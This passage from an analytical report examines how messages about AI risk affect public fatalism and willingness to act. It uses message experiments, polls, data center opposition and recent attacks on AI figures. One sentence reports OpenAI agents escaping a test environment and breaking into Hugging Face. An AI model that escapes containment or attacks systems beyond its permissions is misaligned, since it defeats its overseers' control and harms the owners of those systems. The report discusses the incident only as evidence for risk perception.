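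These results seem to contradict the petition experiment, in which readers of the pessimistic speech were more willing to act than readers of the optimistic one. But the pessimistic speech came with a promise of protection, and the petition gave readers a way to demand it. The British and American participants read a forecast in which the job losses had already happened, and they could reasonably have concluded that there was nothing left to decide. Granulo and colleagues did not test this or any other psychological explanation, as AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* notes, and neither research team measured fatalism.

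### Layoffs that seem inevitable

The best evidence that fatalism matters here comes from earlier research on industrial robots. *Structural shocks and political participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2026) compared US areas that lost income to robots with those that lost income to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2016. It used robot adoption in Europe and Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate these effects from local politics. The two shocks reduced household income by similar amounts, but only robots lowered turnout in presidential elections, by about a million voters per eight-year cycle.

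The researchers also showed people news of layoffs and attributed them to either automation or trade. Participants considered the layoffs equally important in both cases, but 49.5 percent thought the automation layoffs were inevitable, compared with 30.3 percent for trade. Only 6 percent thought the federal government could prevent the automation layoffs, compared with 21 percent for trade. These participants were not the people who had stopped voting, so the link between the two findings is an inference. Campaigns also spent less on advertising in areas with more automation, which may have lowered turnout by itself.

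Still, the 6 percent helps make sense of the petition experiment, in which nearly two thirds of the control group wanted policymakers to intervene. The surveys asked different questions, and some people may want retraining or unemployment benefits rather than a way to prevent layoffs. But many people probably ask for government action without expecting it to save any jobs. They worry and want intervention but lack response efficacy, and a speech that makes the losses look worse doesn't give it to them.

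Worry about jobs seems to affect support for AI regulation. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports from an 11-country survey that demand for strict rules on workplace AI falls sharply when AI creates jobs as well as eliminating them. A campaign could therefore talk only about layoffs if all it needs is favorable polls, but to get signatures or votes it probably also has to persuade people that layoffs are a political choice. Granulo recommends telling people that democratic decisions can shape AI's effect on work, but the published experiments did not test that message.

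## What carries over from climate, pandemics and nuclear war to AI

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI, but in the automation study hardly anyone thought the government could prevent layoffs. People reading about a vaccine rarely have such doubts about whether the remedy would work, which is one reason findings about other dangers may not hold for AI. The table compares nine messages by what they changed and whether people had something effective to do.

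| Message | Audience | What moved | What did not | Effective action on offer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate doom text | 59,440 people in 63 countries (all groups) | Willingness to share a post (up); tree planting (slightly down) | Belief, average policy support | A small private task |
| Collective efficacy message on climate | 31,324 US adults (all groups) | Public and political advocacy | Other messages did best for letters and donations | Yes, several political actions |
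| Funny nature video | 1,507 US adults | Belief in climate change, perceived risk (slightly) | Policy support, intentions | No, only a call to "take action" |
| Higher estimate of COVID-19's infectiousness | 3,610 US and UK adults | Willingness to avoid high-risk people (slightly down) | Willingness to work from home | Yes, personal precautions |
| Essay arguing that distancing works | 851 US residents (all groups) | Fatalism (down), support for distancing (up) | Fear and anxiety | Yes, distancing |
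| COVID-19 memes | 748 US adults | Mood | Anxiety, stress, confidence in coping | No |
| *The Day After* | About 100 million Americans | Attention to nuclear war, intentions to join antinuclear activities | Views on nuclear policy | Not in the film, but the freeze movement had one |
| Fearful article about AI | 1,200 Americans (all groups) | Perceived risk, support for a regulator and a pause | Costly action not measured | Not in the article |
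| Pessimistic speech about AI and jobs | 11,418 adults in three countries (all groups) | Demand for government intervention | Willingness to sign a petition | Yes, a petition with uncertain effects |

Most of these messages changed what people felt, noticed or expected more than what they were willing to do. Jokes mainly improved people's mood. Frightening messages seldom made people give up. The two declines in the table, in tree planting and in avoiding high-risk people, were small, and time pressure or a reassuring correction may explain them better than despair does.

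The messages that made people more willing to act usually gave them reason to think action would work. *The Day After* is an exception, but many of its viewers had already heard of the nuclear freeze.

### Action that depends on institutions

Fear appeals in health campaigns had larger effects when they included an efficacy statement. Most of those campaigns recommended something one person could do, such as getting a vaccine. Few individual actions have a comparable effect on the risk from AI. For example, someone who stops using a chatbot does not make the next model safer. People who want to reduce the danger have to rely on a legislature, a regulator or a company.

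Suppose a woman is 95 percent sure that she can get a tetanus shot and 90 percent sure that it works. Her confidence that acting will protect her is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 percent. She may be equally sure that she can write to her representative about AI. But if she sees a 10 percent chance that people like her can get a law passed and a 50 percent chance that the law would prevent a disaster, her confidence is only 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.50, or just under 5 percent. A link that makes writing effortless would raise it only to 5 percent. Evidence that such campaigns succeed 20 percent of the time would double it.

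When the remedy is political, response efficacy depends on both whether institutions will respond and whether their response will help. The health experiments provide little evidence about the first. Hart and Feldman measured both for climate change, and their encouraging articles did not clearly change either. An AI campaign probably can't convince people that officials listen just by saying so, and needs examples of officials doing it.

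### Data centers as a test of public pressure

The best recent examples come from fights over data centers. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups had grown from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

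Legislators in 14 states also proposed moratoriums on new data centers, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) links to announcements of a New York moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centers, the largest type, and a temporary pause in Cleveland. Some governments now restrict data centers before any developer has proposed one.

Opponents have kept blocking and delaying data centers since then, although the pace is hard to judge. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) counts 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, about half the first-quarter value. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports an estimated $64 billion in halted investments for the third quarter. Counts that include delays can't be compared directly with counts of cancellations, because a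 delayed data center may still open.

These cases are good evidence that officials respond to residents, but much weaker evidence that residents can reduce catastrophic risk. Most of the opposition concerns energy, water, land and electricity bills. A company that loses a site in one county can look for another, and an AI model trained elsewhere is just as dangerous. Residents also have more influence over zoning disputes than over most AI policy, because a few local officials decide them and have to face residents afterwards.

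Companies have more influence over laws that regulate AI models directly. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required documentation and reviews for a narrow class of advanced models. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry's power, much of the industry fought the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress warned Governor Gavin Newsom about its effect on innovation. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, though he signed a narrower AI safety law the following year. Campaigners who tell only the data center stories would lead supporters to overestimate their chances of passing state laws.

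Stories about successful local campaigns might still help. In the experiment by Page and colleagues, a fictional story about political campaigning did more for climate advocacy than news of a law. An account of how residents of one town stopped a data center could have a similar effect, but it might increase opposition to data centers rather than support for testing AI systems.

### Experts who disagree

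Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet. The comedy segment in which Bill Nye and other scientists drown out a few doubters worked because it showed that agreement. Nobody could honestly stage the same scene about extinction from AI, because some prominent researchers consider it likely and others dismiss it, so findings about scientific consensus are a poor guide for AI campaigns.

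In small AI Impacts polls, arguments for AI risk seemed to backfire when they came with counterarguments, which suggests that such disagreement could matter a good deal.

People can disagree about a probability and still support the same policy, as participants in the Engagious focus groups did. If a law's drawbacks are small, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent may want it as much as someone who says 50 percent. Expert disagreement is probably a bigger obstacle to a measure with large drawbacks, such as a pause in development.

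### No catastrophe to point to

COVID-19 was killing people when researchers tested messages about it, and viewers of *The Day After* knew about Hiroshima. AI has caused no comparable disaster, so a campaign can't assume that its audience already takes the threat seriously.

Incidents have begun to fill part of this gap. An account of OpenAI agents breaking into Hugging Face made catastrophic risks more believable to the Engagious focus groups. The break-in shows that AI systems can escape a test environment and attack other computers, but it is far from showing that they could kill everyone.

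### Developers who warn about their own product

AI is unusual in that some of the best-known people warning about it are also building it. In April 2026, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

Roniger found that people perceived more risk when they considered an article credible, but it's hard to apply that finding to a company's warning about its own product. A listener could reason that executives would never exaggerate a danger that might bring regulation, or could equally suspect them of advertising how powerful their product is. The AI Now Institute gives another reason for suspicion by pointing out that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and was lobbying against a minor safety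 provision 15 months later.

The available evidence suggests distrust is common. The executives' warnings did not convince conservatives in the Engagious focus groups. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. Republicans trusted businesses more than other groups did, but their trust fell the most, from 41 to 35 percent.

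A developer's warning might also lower response efficacy. If the people in charge say they are afraid and carry on anyway, the public may conclude that nobody can stop them. The focus groups did not measure this.

### A danger that people use every day

AI is more like fossil fuels than pandemics or nuclear weapons, because people rely on it and often enjoy using it while worrying about the consequences. In a February survey by the Pew Research Center, 49 percent of US adults said they use AI chatbots, up from about a third in 2024 (The Next Web, 2026). In the same survey, 40 percent thought AI would make society worse, and roughly two thirds thought it was advancing too quickly.

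The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, can be used to check whether frequent AI users resist regulation, as one might expect.

| View | Did not use AI in the past month | Used it many times or almost daily |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 54% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 63% |
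| Opposes new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% |

Heavy users were much less pessimistic than non-users but almost as likely to want more regulation. The 8-point gap on regulation could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 9 points. In the center's previous survey, described in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), even among those who expected AI's impact to be "very positive," 43 percent said the government had done too little.

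This suggests that campaigners don't have to make people dislike AI before asking them to support rules for it. Telling satisfied users that their chatbot is terrible may even put off people who would have agreed with the policy. The survey can't show how heavy users would react to a rule that made their own chatbot slower or more expensive. Their attachment to the product would probably matter in that case.

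### Events that outrun the research

Researchers can take years to design, run and publish an experiment, and the public's views of AI may change in that time. Results from campaigns about slower-moving dangers, and even from early AI experiments such as Menon and Zhang's, may therefore not apply to today's audience.

Surveys suggest that some opinions change much faster than others.

| View among US adults | Earlier survey | Latest survey |
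|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65% (Feb.–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Opposes new data centers in their area (Annenberg) | 49% (Feb.–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

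Pew Research Center (2026) found that general concern rose from 38 to 52 percent between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has hardly changed in the three years since. The large increase in Gallup's figures only returned opinion to its 2023 level of 40 percent.

Opposition to data centers, by contrast, rose by 12 points in four months. The Annenberg researchers found about the same increase among the 1,241 people they interviewed both times, so a change in who answered does not explain it. Those people's demand for regulation and their pessimism about AI did not change detectably. An experiment on general worry about AI may therefore stay relevant for several years, while one on a specific local dispute could be out of date before publication.

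### Party lines that have not settled

Threatening climate advertisements made some right-leaning Americans angry, and a message about collective efficacy lowered their support for climate policy. Climate change had been a partisan issue for decades by then. Conservatives have less reason to assume that a message about AI comes from political opponents, so these findings may not apply to AI.

Pew found in June 2025 that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In earlier years, Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans.

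Politicians' positions can also change. The AI Now Institute cites Senator Ted Cruz's April 2025 investigation of an AI nonprofit as an example of Republicans targeting groups that want laws like SB 1047. By September 2026, Cruz was among the politicians expressing alarm about AI.

The parties do differ, however. In the summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The earlier survey also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any of the eight issues, but it is still large, and it suggests that voters could quickly take sides if party leaders made AI a campaign issue. YouGov's finding that liberals now worry about extinction more than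 conservatives do may be an early sign of such a split.

### Little control is not the same as fatalism

The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* reports Pew's 2025 finding that 57 percent of Americans thought they had little or no control over how AI is used in their lives, while 61 percent wanted more control. The first figure measures how much control people think they have, which is different from fatalism.

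A nurse whose hospital makes her use an AI system to write patient notes, and who has no say over the software, would be among the 57 percent. A fatalist would expect the system to make the same serious errors with or without a law requiring safety tests. If the nurse believes the law would prevent those errors, she is not a fatalist, and her lack of personal control may be why she wants it.

The two Pew figures add up to 118 percent, so at least 18 percent of Americans both felt they had little control and wanted more. If 57 percent still felt that they had little control in the summer of 2026, when 68 percent told Annenberg that the government had done too little, then at least 25 percent felt this way and wanted more regulation (57 + 68 − 100). The real overlap is probably larger.

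This doesn't prove that people are hopeful. Someone could say that a government has done too little and still expect new rules to fail. The Next Web reports that large majorities lack confidence that either the government or AI companies will manage the technology responsibly. That is closer to low response efficacy, though a voter can distrust the current government and expect a better one to succeed. To measure fatalism directly, pollsters could adapt a statement from Hayes and Clerk's questionnaire and ask whether there is "no effective way" to stop AI from causing a catastrophe.

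### The claim that AI is inevitable

Some critics blame the way people talk about AI for making the public passive. The AI Now Institute argues that a new "common sense" makes the industry's current path look inevitable and therefore harder to contest. It cites the Trump administration's message that regulation would make the United States lose a global race. *How to be 'anti-AI' in the 21st century* (2025), a debate piece in an academic journal, describes an "overwhelming sense" that there is no alternative and looks for ways to resist it.

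Both are arguments, not experiments. In the closest tests from other fields, neither Hayes and Clerk's fatalistic COVID-19 essay nor Hart and Feldman's discouraging climate articles made people detectably less willing to act. The research on robots and voter turnout fits the critics' claim better, but it did not test whether hearing that automation is inevitable kept anyone from voting.

People who call AI "inevitable" may also mean that its development is inevitable or that the harm is. Only the second belief is fatalism. A person may think that companies will certainly build more powerful AI and still expect safety rules to make a large difference, just as someone can accept that cars are here to stay and campaign for seat belts. The race argument can lead people from the first belief to the second, because it implies that a country's own rules would only let a less careful rival take the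 lead. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious focus groups had this worry about China.

A direct test could give people one of three texts: a claim that nobody can stop AI development, an account of a community or legislature that changed its course, or an unrelated article. Researchers would then measure participants' fatalism and offer them a chance to write to a representative.

Such an experiment should also look for reactions other than resignation. According to *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people feel desperate. A text could make most readers passive and a few desperate, and an average score would show only the passivity.

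### Violence

The extended parallel process model describes people who follow protective advice and people who avoid the subject. It has no category for people who take a danger seriously and attack someone they consider responsible. Such attacks are very rare, but they have become a concern for anyone who warns the public about AI.

According to federal prosecutors, a 20-year-old Texas man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home on April 10, 2026, then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. A gate caught fire, but nobody was hurt. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) describes a document that police allegedly found on him. It advocated killing AI companies' executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. The Associated Press reports that it also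 discussed "our impending extinction."

Prosecutors brought federal explosives and firearm charges as well as state charges that include two counts of attempted murder. The man pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His lawyer told reporters that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI and had acted during a mental health crisis (Newsday, 2026). *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (Rodríguez, 2026) reports that by July she was attributing his actions to acute psychosis. He is presumed innocent, and the court had scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19.

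If the document is his, it shows that fear of extinction was on his mind, but not that a particular warning, or warnings in general, caused the attack. Millions of people have heard the same claims without hurting anyone, and a person in a psychotic state may build a delusion around whatever subject preoccupies him. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, said he had no role in the organization and had posted about 34 messages on its online forum over roughly two years. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous." The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack.

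Four days before the Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers." The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* describes both attacks and cautions that two incidents do not establish a unified movement. Gunfire also struck Altman's home within days of the Molotov cocktail attack, but *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO* (Barr, 2026) gives no motive.

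Threats seem to have become more common. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, found a rise in direct online threats over AI and data centers, most often to sabotage the buildings. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that local officials have faced threats and that police have arrested residents at public meetings. An arrest at a heated meeting is much less serious than a shooting, so counting them together would exaggerate the violence.

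Message experiments can't show whether warnings raise the risk of violence, because violence is too rare. Suppose researchers followed 11,418 people, as many as took part in the petition study, and none became violent. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 11,418, or about one in 3,800. For a video with 10 million viewers, the study couldn't rule out 2,600 attackers, which is implausibly many. Researchers would learn more from detailed studies of individual cases that examine what the person had read, whether he had tried lawful action first and, if so, why he gave up on it.
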